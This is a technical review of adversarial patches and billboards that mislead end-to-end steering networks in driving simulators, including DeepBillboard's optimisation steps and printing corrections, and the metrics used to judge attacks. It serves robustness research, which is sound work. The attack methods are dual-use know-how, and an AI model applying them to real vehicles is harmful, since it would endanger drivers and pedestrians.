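# Adversarial patches against end-to-end steering networks in driving simulators, and what a natural appearance costs them

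## What is a steering network, and what is an adversarial patch?

An end-to-end steering network is a neural network that maps camera images to a steering command, with no separate steps for lane detection or planning. An adversarial patch is a pattern on one surface in the scene, such as a billboard, whose colours a computer has optimised to make a network give wrong outputs. To test how robust a driving system is, researchers place a patch on or beside a simulated road, let the network drive past, and measure how far the car strays from the path it would otherwise have taken. Some also test how much of the effect remains when the patch must look like an ordinary image.

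### Learning to steer by imitation

Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a very small neural network, steered a vehicle on public roads in 1989, before modern deep learning. Research on patches often uses DAVE-2, a design from the chip maker Nvidia. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) mounted three cameras behind a car's windscreen and recorded video together with the human driver's steering angle. Each training example pairs a single frame with the driver's steering command at that moment. They wrote the command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that driving straight gives zero instead of infinity. Left turns have negative values and right turns have positive ones.

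Training on such pairs is called imitation learning. The network computes a command for each frame, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to bring that command closer to the human one. The quantity it minimises is the mean squared error,

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ( f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ )²

where xᵢ is a frame, yᵢ the human command for it, θ the weights and N the number of frames. Nobody labels lanes or road edges. Whatever the network picks up about them it picks up because it helps to predict the steering. DAVE-2 had nine layers and about 250,000 weights, which is tiny by present standards, and Bojarski and colleagues had collected about 72 hours of driving.

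Good drivers rarely stray from the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to return to it, and a network trained only on these recordings would slowly drift off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added frames from the two side cameras, and frames warped to look as if the car stood off-centre or at an angle. They paired each of these with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Nvidia continued the work under the name PilotNet and kept the corrective frames (*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, 2020). This training makes such a network harder to attack, because a car that a patch has pushed aside will tend to steer back.

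An attack on an image classifier succeeds when it changes the right label to a wrong one, such as "3" to "7". A steering network outputs a single number, so it has no such boundary between right and wrong. Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Driving* that a shift from 1.00 to 0.99 probably doesn't affect the drive. They count an attack as successful only if it moves the steering further than random noise of the same size would. Direction also matters, because the attacker can only push the number up or down, and the same push may be harmless on a straight road and serious on a bend. No human command exists for each frame while a simulated car is driving, so Wu and colleagues treat the network's output on the unaltered image as correct. They argue that if this output is already badly wrong, the car is in danger without any attack.

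### Following the gradient

Write f(x) for the steering command that the network computes from an image x, and suppose that the image consists of n pixel values. For a small change η to the image,

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · η

The gradient ∇f(x) is a list of n numbers, one for each pixel value, which give the rate at which the steering changes as that value rises. Backpropagation, the same algorithm that computes the weight updates in training, yields the whole list in one pass. Now let no pixel value change by more than ε. Each term in the product is largest when the change has the full size ε and the same sign as its entry in the gradient:

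η = ε · sign( ∇f(x) )

This pushes the steering towards larger values, and a minus sign in front pushes it the other way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived this rule for classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, with the training loss in place of f, and called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The total shift is about ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the gradient's entries and n is the number of pixel values. Because n is large for a camera image, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output. With random noise, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and their sum typically grows only with the square root of n.

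The approximation is good only close to x, so one large step can miss. The basic iterative method of *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) takes many small steps instead and clips the pixel values after each one, so that they stay within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this in the general form of projected gradient descent (PGD). For a steering network it reads

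x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇f(x(t)) ) ]

with α the size of a step and Π the projection, which returns the image to the nearest one that the rules of the attack allow. FGSM is the case of a single step. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses lay close together with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. Their tests used classifiers of small images, so for steering networks the conjecture holds only by analogy.

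All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them but can send images to the network and observe its outputs, or compute the attack on a different network and hope it also works on the target. Developers who test their own network already have the weights, and the white-box attack is usually the harsher test.

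### From the whole image to one surface

Wu and colleagues applied these methods to the entire camera image. They trained a network of the DAVE-2 type on about 8,000 frames from a simulator and attacked it in two ways. The image-specific attack computes a fresh FGSM perturbation for every frame. The image-agnostic attack uses one perturbation for the whole drive. To find it, a program goes through a recorded drive, and wherever the network still steers in the unwanted direction, it looks for a small extra change that reverses the sign of the output. It adds a fraction of that change to the common perturbation and then shrinks the result back to the permitted size. Averaged over 800 attacks, the steering moved by the following amounts, on a scale where −1 is left and 1 is right:

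| Size ε | Random noise | Image-agnostic | Image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0373 | 0.1448 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.1109 | 0.4779 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.1294 | 0.7329 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.1131 | 1.4895 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.1275 | 2.4469 |

At ε = 1, apparently one level on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness, the image-specific attack shifts the steering by almost a quarter of its full range, about 240 times as far as noise does. This roughly fits the linear argument, since the images hold 153,600 pixel values, the square root of which is about 390. The image-agnostic column is more instructive for patches. Its values stop growing at about ε = 2, which Wu and colleagues attribute to limited generalisation, as a stronger common perturbation raises the output on some frames and lowers it on others. A patch on a billboard faces the same difficulty because it also keeps the same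 pattern from frame to frame.

These figures come from a small network of a 2016 design in a simple simulator, so they are weak evidence about larger driving systems. Wu and colleagues also treat ε inconsistently, in one place as a limit on the largest change to any pixel value and in another as a limit on the overall length of the perturbation. The comparison between the image-specific attack and noise is still valid, because both add or subtract exactly ε everywhere, but the gap between the two attacks is less certain.

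The larger limitation of a whole-image attack is that it requires access to the network's input. Wu and colleagues inserted the perturbation into the data passing from the simulator to the network, which on a real car would mean controlling the camera feed. *DPatch* (2018), a paper on attacks against object detectors, states that changing every pixel is usually not feasible for systems such as autonomous vehicles.

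A patch needs no access to the feed. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced one region of an image completely and left the rest alone. They defined an operator A(p, x, l, t), which applies a transformation t (a rotation or a change of scale) to the patch p and pastes it into the image x at location l. Then they searched by gradient descent for

p̂ = argmax E[ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

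that is, for the patch that makes the wrong label ŷ most probable on average over many images, places and transformations. The average is what frees the patch from any particular background. In their demonstration a classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% once a printed sticker lay beside the fruit. As a control they inserted a picture of a real toaster, which worked far less well. The counterpart in steering research is the benign patch, an ordinary image on the same surface, which shows how much of a deviation comes from the mere presence of a picture there.

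For a steering network, the steering command itself replaces the logarithm, with a plus or minus sign for the direction, and the car's views of the surface as it approaches replace the random placements. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) uses a roadside billboard that covers about 400 of the 32,400 pixels in the image when the car is about 28 metres away. Such a small area can matter because a patch does not have to be invisible, so its pixels can change by much more than one level. If every pixel on a grey billboard could be changed freely, its 1,200 colour values could each move by about 127 levels, and in the linear sum that would outweigh a change of one level in all 97,200 values of the image. This comparison is crude because it assumes that the network is as sensitive to the billboard as to the road, and it applies the linear approximation to changes much larger than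 those for which it holds.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test runs the network on recorded images, and the car does not act on the predictions. In a closed-loop test, each prediction moves the simulated car and so changes the next image. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two, calling them offline and online testing, for three publicly available steering networks with no attack involved. In each of 90 simulated scenarios, a network passed offline if its average prediction error stayed below 2.5 degrees, and passed online if it kept the car within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two results disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline but failed online. In the other two, it failed offline but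 passed online, with the car close to the limit when the road ended.

Small errors accumulate, so a network that is always half a degree off looks accurate on a recording but ends up in the wrong lane. Average error also doesn't show when the errors happen. Codevilla, López and colleagues found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. Researchers still rely heavily on squared error over recorded drives, although it is a crude measure of safe driving according to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

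Feedback can also work against an attack. Von Stein and colleagues explain that one wrong prediction is unlikely to turn the car for long, because the vehicle limits how fast the steering angle can change and the network processes dozens more images within the second. A large open-loop error on a few frames may therefore have little effect on the car's path, while a small error that persists may take the car off the road. A patch's open-loop error alone is not enough to predict which will happen.

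### The simulators

Closed-loop tests of patches need a simulator that can draw the patch as it would appear from the moving car. DAVE-2's first simulator replayed recorded video, warping each frame to match where the network had steered the car, and put the car back on course whenever it strayed more than a metre from the lane's centre. The simulators in later work generate the whole scene.

Von Stein and colleagues chose BeamNG, a simulator known for its detailed vehicle physics, because it can advance one step at a time, so the optimisation can run between frames. It also lets a program alter the billboard and read the car's position, camera image and steering angle. They rebuilt DAVE-2 for BeamNG and trained it on 82,193 images. The trained network could follow the centre of a racetrack road indefinitely. Two BeamNG runs from the same starting point differ slightly, so the team drove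 past each finished billboard ten times.

CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (*CARLA*, 2017) built it on a commercial game engine, with a server that computes the scene and a Python client that sends steering, throttle and brake commands. It provides camera images with the exact depth and object class of every pixel, lets the user set the weather and lighting, and records collisions and how much of the car overlaps a pavement or the wrong lane. The first version had two towns. CARLA is still widely used: the traffic-scenario tool in *CARJAN* (2025) runs on version 0.9.15, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses six of that version's towns.

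The Udacity simulator, from the online school of that name, offers much less. It sends out the front camera's image and accepts steering commands. That was enough for Wu and colleagues to test their two attacks. The image-specific attack took the car off the road within several seconds, while the image-agnostic one mainly made the car hard to control at sharp corners.

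## How can a roadside billboard change a steering prediction?

A billboard's colours enter a steering network's calculation just as lane markings do. It is harder to find one picture that pushes the output in the same direction for as long as the billboard is in view. *DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018; revised version published at ICSE 2020) proposed a method for this. The attack is white-box and works on recorded video, so all of its results are open-loop.

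### Why one frame is not enough

A passing car records the billboard dozens of times, from different distances and angles. One recording that Zhou and colleagues chose shows an 80-frame drive round a bend, during which the billboard grows from 51 × 51 pixels to 155 × 156. One pixel in the smallest view covers the same area of the billboard as about nine pixels in the largest, so fine detail blurs into an average when the car is far away. The billboard also moves outwards in the image as the car approaches, and the network may respond differently to the same colour in a new place and against a new background. A pattern computed for a single frame may therefore have no effect, or the opposite effect, a few frames later.

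The later *PhysGAN* paper (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2020), from partly the same team, calls this the "one-to-many" challenge. The set of views also varies with the car's speed, its route and the camera's frame rate. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider all the frames that any drive past the billboard could produce. A pattern that works on nearly all of them would also work on any particular drive. They approximate this set with several videos, because nobody can record all of it. Using more videos makes the pattern more reliable but slows the computation.

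### Fitting one pattern into every frame

To prepare a real billboard, the team gave it one flat colour and painted its four corners in a contrasting colour so that a program could find them in each frame. They then drove past with a camera behind the windscreen. Existing driving recordings have no painted corners, so the team tracked the billboard's corners with a video-editing program and corrected the positions by hand where necessary.

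Four corners are enough to work out where every point of a flat pattern belongs in the image. Kong and colleagues, who face the same task, name the classical perspective mapping as their method. It sends a point (u, v) on the pattern to a point (x, y) in the image:

x = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + 1)

y = (h₄u + h₅v + h₆) / (h₇u + h₈v + 1)

Each corner gives two equations, so the four corners determine the eight unknowns h₁ to h₈. Their values differ from frame to frame, so we write pᵢ for the mapping into frame i.

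The task is then to find one pattern Δ that solves

Δ* = argmin Σᵢ −L( f(xᵢ + pᵢ(Δ)), Aᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a recorded frame, f is the steering network, and L is a loss that grows with the gap between its two arguments. The plus sign stands for pasting the pattern Δ over the billboard, and the minus sign means that minimising the expression makes the gap as large as possible. The mapping pᵢ varies by frame, but all frames share the same Δ, so any change to the pattern affects all of them. Aᵢ is the steering angle that the attack tries to move the prediction away from. In the 2020 version, Zhou and colleagues normally set it to f(xᵢ), the network's prediction with the original billboard in place.

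A loss that measures only the size of the gap would reward an error to the left in one frame and an error to the right in the next. The algorithm prevents this by multiplying every gradient by 1 for an attack to the left or by −1 for an attack to the right. The main measure of success, the average angle error, also has a sign:

M₀ = (1/n) · Σᵢ ( f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ) )

where xᵢ′ is frame i with the pattern in it and n is the number of frames. Errors in opposite directions cancel.

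### When the frames disagree

The search starts from a billboard of one flat colour. Zhou and colleagues found that gold, blue and green worked best. The program then repeats the following steps, often for several hundred rounds:

1. Shuffle the frames and split them into batches, so that the search doesn't settle early on a pattern that suits only the start of the video.
2. For each frame in a batch, compute how the objective changes with each pixel of the image, and multiply by the chosen direction.
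3. Set the gradient to zero outside the billboard, and keep only the k pixels with the most influence.
4. Carry these values back through the reversed mapping to the shared pattern.
5. Where several frames propose a change to the same pixel of the pattern, merge the proposals.
6. Scale the result, add it to the current pattern, paste this trial pattern into the frames and run the network on them.
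7. Keep the trial if the total steering error has grown. Otherwise discard it, except that now and then a random draw lets a worse pattern through. This exception, known as simulated annealing, helps the search escape from a pattern that no small change would improve.

The limit k in step 3 is meant to reduce conflicts between frames. For n frames and a pattern of m pixels, Zhou and colleagues choose k so that n·k < m, which leaves enough pixels for each frame to have its own. Several frames may still pick the same pixel, so the team implemented three alternative rules for merging the proposed gradients. The program uses the largest of them, their sum, or the one that most improves the overall objective.

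A small example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. The attack aims to the left, which counts as positive, and three frames propose a change to the red value of the same pixel. The gradients, in degrees of steering per brightness level, are +0.06 in the far frame, −0.04 in the middle frame and −0.03 in the near frame. With a step size of 500, the frames propose changes of +30, −20 and −15 levels. If the linear approximation holds, the rules have these effects, in degrees:

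| Rule | Change in red value | Far | Middle | Near | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient | +30 | +1.80 | −1.20 | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| Sum | −5 | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Best proposal overall | −20 | −1.20 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 |

The largest-gradient rule uses only the far frame's proposal, and the total falls. Step 7 would normally reject this trial if no other pixel changed. The sum is the ordinary gradient of an objective over all three frames, so it points in the right direction, but the proposals almost cancel and the step is tiny. The last rule selects −20, since −15 would gain only 0.15 degrees and +30 would lose 0.30. This moves the steering prediction for the far frame 1.2 degrees further to the right, which is the wrong direction, but the gains in the other two frames outweigh that loss. In the actual algorithm, many pixels change together, and step 7 tests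 only their combined effect.

It isn't entirely clear which rule produced the main results. Zhou and colleagues say they handle overlaps by choosing the best proposal, but in the experiments they call the largest gradient the default. They also argue that simple pooling, such as taking the largest gradient, helps single frames but lowers the overall objective. In their comparison, the largest gradient did well with batches of five frames and the sum did well with batches of ten, and they found no clear reason to prefer either. The starting colour had a more consistent effect, with yellow doing better than green.

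The limit on k was less useful than its rationale suggests. The team varied k between 5 and 100 on the 80-frame bend, and larger values usually gave a larger average error and a faster search. The exception was a pattern computed from only the first 40 frames, where a large k made the result worse because the billboard is small and many updates fall on the same few pixels. Patterns computed from later frames, where the billboard fills more of the image, reached higher average errors than those from the first 40, as expected. In all these runs the gains slowed after about 400 rounds.

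### Allowing for the camera and the printer

A printed pattern reaches the network in different colours from those the program computed, because a printer can't produce every colour, and light and the camera change the printed ones.

To correct for the camera, Zhou and colleagues compare the billboard's flat colour with its colour in the recording. If pure yellow (255, 255, 0) is recorded as (200, 200, 0), the correction for that frame is (55, 55, 0), which the program adds in step 4. They use one correction for the whole image because they observed almost the same difference at every pixel. However, a billboard of one colour can show this only for that colour, and the finished pattern contains many colours.

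For the printer, they give each pixel colour p′ a non-printability score,

NPS(p′) = Π |p′ − p|

where the product runs over all the colours p that the printer can produce. The score is zero if p′ matches any one of them and grows as p′ moves away from them all. (Zhou and colleagues describe it in words as the maximum distance to a printable colour, which would be a different quantity.) The program adds up the scores of all the pixels and keeps the sum low while it searches for a large steering error.

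### Tests on recorded drives

The digital tests used four networks. Three are public versions of DAVE-2, which Zhou and colleagues label Dave_V1, Dave_V2 and Dave_V3. Dave_V1 is the original design. Dave_V2 initialises its weights differently and lacks the first normalisation layer. Dave_V3 has fewer layers and was trained with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step. The fourth network, Epoch, comes from a Udacity steering competition. Its trained weights weren't public, so the team trained it on Udacity's 101,396 images.

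The test scenes came from that collection, from 45,568 images that a GitHub user had recorded to test a DAVE network, and from KITTI, a research collection of 14,999 images from a camera-equipped station wagon. The team drew seven scenes at random from those in which the whole billboard was visible in the first frame and covered more than 400 pixels. The billboard's share of the image follows from the dimensions that they list:

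| Scene | Frames | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave, straight | 54 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Dave, curve | 34 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Udacity, straight | 22 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Udacity, curve | 80 | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| KITTI, straight 1 | 20 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| KITTI, straight 2 | 21 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| KITTI, curve | 21 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

All four networks changed their steering in all seven scenes. The largest average angle error for any network and scene was 41.93 degrees. Dave_V2 was the most vulnerable, averaging more than 16.7 degrees in every scene, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that it was underfitted, meaning it had not learned its task well. Dave_V1 averaged more than 10 degrees in six scenes. Dave_V3 was the most robust, with averages from 0.44 to 25.01 degrees, and Epoch fell between Dave_V3 and the other two.

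Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for Dave_V3's robustness. The first is dropout, which they think deactivates part of the pattern's influence. In standard practice, though, dropout is active only during training, so it could help only indirectly, by changing the weights the network learns. The second reason, that Dave_V3 was trained on images cropped to the road surface, is more convincing, because Epoch also has dropout but was trained without this cropping, and the billboard affected it more. But the two networks differ in other ways, and nobody retrained one of them with only the cropping changed.

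The errors usually grew as the billboard filled more of the image. In the Dave curve scene, however, Dave_V1 made its largest errors in the middle frames, when the billboard was still fairly small. Size also doesn't explain why Dave_V1's steering prediction shifted by less than 10 degrees only in the first straight KITTI scene. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small space the billboard takes up, but according to the dimensions they report, it reaches 3.1% of the image, more than in three of the scenes where the attack did better.

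The digital figures probably overstate what a pattern would do on a new drive, because the team seems to have tested each pattern on the same frames it used to compute that pattern. The tests also didn't include a benign patch, so it is unclear how much of each shift any other picture would have caused.

### The printed billboard

In the road test, a person drove an ordinary car along a straight lane on a campus while a camera recorded the view. Dave_V1 computed a steering angle for each recorded frame, but the car did not act on these predictions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, a real-world test would need autonomous vehicles, which they did not have. *Deep Billboard*, a repository by the GitHub user SeUnv with code for replicating the experiments, includes a test script that likewise runs the Dave network on stored camera images and draws the predicted direction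 as an arrow.

The billboard measured 6 by 4 feet (about 1.8 by 1.2 metres). The team first filmed it in plain white and then in gold, driving along the middle of the lane and slightly to either side. They drove at 10 miles an hour to collect plenty of frames. Each recording began about 30 metres away and ended as the car passed. The program used these videos to compute one pattern to push the steering left and another to push it right. The team then pasted the printed patterns on the billboard and drove past at 20 miles an hour, in sunshine, under cloud and at dusk.

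In the results below, the expected error is the average when the program pastes the pattern into the earlier videos, and the measured error is the average with the printed pattern. Positive angles are to the left. The last column gives the share of frames with an error above 19.8 degrees.

| Light | Push | Expected error | Measured error | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 32% |
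| Sunny | right | −20.09° | −15.49° | 19% |
| Dusk | left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 100% |
| Dusk | right | −26.54° | −8.45° | 0% |
| Cloudy | left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 0% |
| Cloudy | right | −20.40° | −11.37° | 26% |

All six averages are in the intended direction. In the sunny recording, predictions with the white billboard stayed almost straight at every distance, so the presence of a board there does not explain the shifts. But a plain white board is a weak control for a colourful one, and an ordinary advertisement would have been more informative.

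In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the error measured with printed patterns was between 32% and 77% of the expected error, and about half on average. These figures don't support their statement that the measured error is in many cases only slightly below the expected one. The results also varied a good deal with the light. The pattern that pushed the steering to the left had its strongest effect at dusk, when the pattern that pushed it to the right had its weakest. There appears to be only one result for each combination of pattern and light, so it is impossible to tell how much of this variation is due to the light and how much to chance. The comparison also adds some noise, because nobody can film the same moment both with and without a printed pattern, so the baseline has to come from another drive.

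The threshold of 19.8 degrees needs some care. Zhou and colleagues derive it from the formula

distance off track = v · t · sin(α′ − α)

where v is the car's speed, t the time for which the error lasts, α the original steering angle and α′ the attacked one. At 20 miles an hour an error of 19.8 degrees gives one metre in a third of a second, and they count a metre as dangerous because Nvidia's simulator used the same distance to trigger a correction. Altogether 268 of 900 frames passed the threshold. But the formula treats the steering angle as the direction in which the car travels. In the Udacity recordings the angle is that of the steering wheel, which typically turns about fifteen times as far as the front wheels. If the output of Dave_V1 is on this scale, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles would move only about 4 centimetres sideways in that third of a second, by a rough calculation.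 If the output is the angle of the front wheels, it would move about 60 centimetres. An error that lasts for the whole approach would add up to more in either case, provided that the network does not steer back.

The team added recordings of abnormal driving to the videos it used to compute the patterns, to try to account for a car that had already gone off course. These recordings can cover only the deviations the drivers thought to perform. In later closed-loop tests, von Stein and colleagues found that patterns computed from recorded frames weaken as the car leaves the recorded path.

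## How do researchers decide that an attack worked?

Zhou and colleagues could judge their patches only by the network's predictions. In a simulator, researchers can also record the car's path and count the drives that end in a crash. These measures often give different results, so whether an attack counts as successful depends on which one researchers use.

### Angle, distance and failure rate

The average angle error (AAE) was Zhou and colleagues' main measure. Von Stein and colleagues compute it over the N images of a test drive as

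AAE = (1/N) · Σ ( ψ_orig − ψ_pert )

where ψ_orig is the steering without the patch and ψ_pert the steering with it. Their commands run from −1 for full left to 1 for full right, so a positive average means that the patch moved the steering to the left. Zhou and colleagues subtract in the opposite order but count angles to the left as positive, so the sign has the same meaning in both papers. The units differ, since Zhou and colleagues report degrees and von Stein and colleagues report fractions of full steering.

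In a closed loop, ψ_orig could be the network's output for the same image without the patch, or its output at the same moment of the unattacked drive. The second definition would mix the patch's effect with steering corrections made after the car goes off course. Von Stein and colleagues describe the AAE as the average effect per image on the network's behaviour, which fits the first definition better.

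The average distance from the original trajectory (ADOT) describes the car's path. It can be written as

ADOT = (1/T) · Σ d( pₜ, P )

where pₜ is the car's position at step t, d is its distance in metres from the path P driven without the attack, and T is the number of steps after the patch begins to take effect. Distances are never negative, so deviations to the left and right don't cancel, but the result no longer shows which way the car went.

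The crash or road-departure rate is the share of test drives in which the car crashes or leaves the road. Von Stein and colleagues call this the attacker's success rate, while other papers use "success rate" for the share of drives that the car completes. Each rate in von Stein and colleagues' main comparison covers 500 drives, ten past each of 50 patches. Drives past the same patch are not independent, so a rate of 26% could mean that 13 patches always work and the rest never do, or that all 50 work about a quarter of the time.

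The rate can also depend heavily on the threshold researchers choose. When von Stein and colleagues tried to force a lane change, a little over 50% of the drives passed within one metre of the target points, and over 85% passed within two metres. Ul Haq and colleagues record the car's maximum distance from the centre of its lane and cap it at 1.5 metres, because by then the car has left the lane. Liang, Jiao and colleagues, in *WIP* (2021), set the limit at 0.735 metres for a highway. They tested a patch on the road surface against OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that detects the lane lines before it plans a path. The simulated car strayed more than a metre, far enough to enter the opposite lane, and then returned to its own. This drive counts as a failure if judged by the car's maximum distance from the lane centre, but not if judged by its final position.

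### How far a steering error moves the car

*DeepManeuver* reports enough data about its BeamNG car to estimate roughly how far a given steering error would move it. The estimates below are calculated from those data. Von Stein and colleagues did not measure them.

At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, full steering turns this car by 29.96° per second. Suppose that the response is linear and that a patch adds a steady error of 0.2 on a straight road. The car then turns by 0.2 × 29.96 ≈ 6° per second. If v is the speed and ω the turning rate in radians per second, the sideways drift after t seconds is

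y = (v/ω) · (1 − cos ωt) ≈ ½ · v · ω · t²

With v = 11.1, ω = 0.105 and t = 2, this gives a drift of about 2.3 metres, compared with about 0.6 metres after one second. The drift grows with the square of time, so an error of 0.1 lasting four seconds moves the car about 4.6 metres, twice as far as an error of 0.2 lasting two seconds.

A single bad frame has much less effect. The network receives 15 images per second, so each prediction steers the car for only a fifteenth of a second. Even at full steering, the car turns by at most 2° and moves about a centimetre sideways in that time. It then continues in the new direction until the network corrects it.

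The same formula shows that the average angle error reveals little about the path. Each row below covers two seconds (30 frames) and gives the average without its sign.

| Error during the two seconds | Average angle error | Drift at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in every frame | 0.2 | 2.3 m |
| 0.2 to the left for one second, then 0.2 to the right | 0 | 1.2 m |
| 1 in the first frame, then none | 0.033 | 0.8 m |
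| 0.033 in every frame | 0.033 | 0.4 m |
| None until the last frame, then 1 | 0.033 | 0.01 m |

In the second row, the car turns 6° to the left and then straightens out. The errors cancel in the average, but the car doesn't move back, and on a highway it would have crossed the lane line. The last three rows have the same average, yet their drifts range from a centimetre to almost a metre, because an early error has more time to move the car sideways. This assumes a constant speed, wheels that respond at once and a network that never steers back. A trained network usually does, so the drift in a real closed-loop test would tend to be smaller.

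### When the measures disagree

In their main comparison, von Stein and colleagues report all three measures for each road, attack method and direction. They ran DeepManeuver, which updates the patch as the car drives, against their own reimplementation of DeepBillboard. The patches were grids of coloured squares. Five of the results are enough to show the problem:

| Method | Road | Push | Grid | Crashed or left road | ADOT | AAE |
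|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBillboard | straight | left | 10×10 | 0.0% | 1.99 m | 0.013 |
| DeepBillboard | straight | right | 10×10 | 99.4% | 2.35 m | −0.180 |
| DeepBillboard | right-hand bend | right | 15×15 | 6.3% | 2.34 m | −0.258 |
| DeepManeuver | straight | left | 5×5 | 26.4% | 3.06 m | −0.056 |
| DeepManeuver | right-hand bend | left | 5×5 | 54.6% | 1.86 m | 0.060 |

On the straight road, the average distance for DeepBillboard is only 36 centimetres larger to the right than to the left, but the failure rate rises from zero to almost 100%. On the right-hand bend, a push to the right produces practically the same distance and an even larger angle error, yet only about 6% of the drives fail. One likely reason is that neither average reflects the shape of the road. A car that turns right too early on a right-hand bend is still turning the same way as the road, whereas the same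 turn on a straight road leads to the edge.

On the straight road, DeepManeuver's attack succeeded in pushing the car to the left in more than a quarter of the drives, but the average angle error was to the right. Von Stein and colleagues point out that the car strayed slightly to the right when the attack failed, which was in most drives. The average therefore describes neither the successful attacks nor the failed ones. Averaging absolute errors would avoid the cancellation but would also count errors in the wrong direction as successes, so it is better to report both averages.

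In the last row, more than half of the drives failed although the average angle error was just 0.060. By the formula above, a steady error of that size would move the car about 0.7 metres in two seconds. Von Stein and colleagues suggest that a low average can accompany a high failure rate because small deviations add up over time or because one large error comes at a critical moment. They also warn that the average distance can be low when a car swerves back and forth, or when it deviates widely and then recovers. They conclude that the averages are useful only together with the failure rate.

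### Scores for a whole route

CARLA's leaderboard, a benchmark for driving agents, scores a drive through a town with traffic. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, used the measures of its version 1.0. Route completion R is the percentage of the route that the car covers before it gets stuck or runs out of time. The infraction penalty P starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor:

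| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.5 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.6 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.7 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.8 |

The driving score is the product of the two:

DS = R × P

For example, a car that covers 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

Sahu and colleagues distorted the camera images of two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a single route of 1,130 metres. They didn't use patches, but their results show how an attack can affect the score. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and stayed an average of 0.23 metres from the lane's centre. When they blurred every fourth frame, its score fell to 18, even though it stayed closer to the centre, at an average of 0.13 metres. The penalty of 0.18 matches one collision with a pedestrian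 and two with vehicles (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). A test that recorded only the car's distance from its path would have missed these serious accidents.

An agent's score can also rise under attack. Interfuser covered 74% of the route without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored a perfect 100 in three of the nine tests with simulated electromagnetic interference. Results from one route in dense traffic probably vary a lot by chance, which is a more plausible explanation than interference improving the driving.

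The penalty alone is no more reliable. Under the strongest interference, applied to every frame, Transfuser covered less than 0.3% of the route but kept a perfect penalty of 1, because a car that gets stuck at the start has little opportunity to break the rules.

### Prediction error and driving quality

Open-loop tests are much easier to run, but they are enough only if prediction errors are a good guide to driving. Codevilla and colleagues examined this for ordinary driving, without attacks. They trained 45 networks in CARLA, varying the training data, network depth and training method. At several stages of training, each network attempted 25 trips through a town. They then computed the correlation between a network's error on recorded drives and the share of trips it completed. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean none. The figures below are for a town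 and weather that the networks had not seen in training, and they exclude the half of the networks with the worst offline results. The signs are omitted because lower error should go with more completed trips.

| Offline measure | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, recordings with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error, three cameras | 0.77 |
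| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with a large error relative to the correct steering | 0.64 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |

Better recordings brought the greatest improvement. Side cameras and disturbed steering provide views from a car that is off course, so the error on these images also reflects whether a network can steer back. Weighting errors by speed or adding them up over successive frames did not help, although the drift calculation suggests that it should. Even the best measure for the front camera was a limited guide to driving. Of the two networks with similar errors, one made a large error in a turn and crashed on every trip, while the other completed most of its trips.

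The results from Codevilla and colleagues are a reason to distrust patch tests that measure errors only on frames from the original path, as Zhou and colleagues' tests did. This evidence is indirect, because Codevilla and colleagues compared different networks, not different patches on one network.

They also found that closed-loop measures agree only partly with one another. The share of completed trips correlated at 0.8 with the average distance covered towards the goal and at 0.77 with the distance driven between infractions, but those two distances correlated at only 0.44 with each other. They recommend using several measures.

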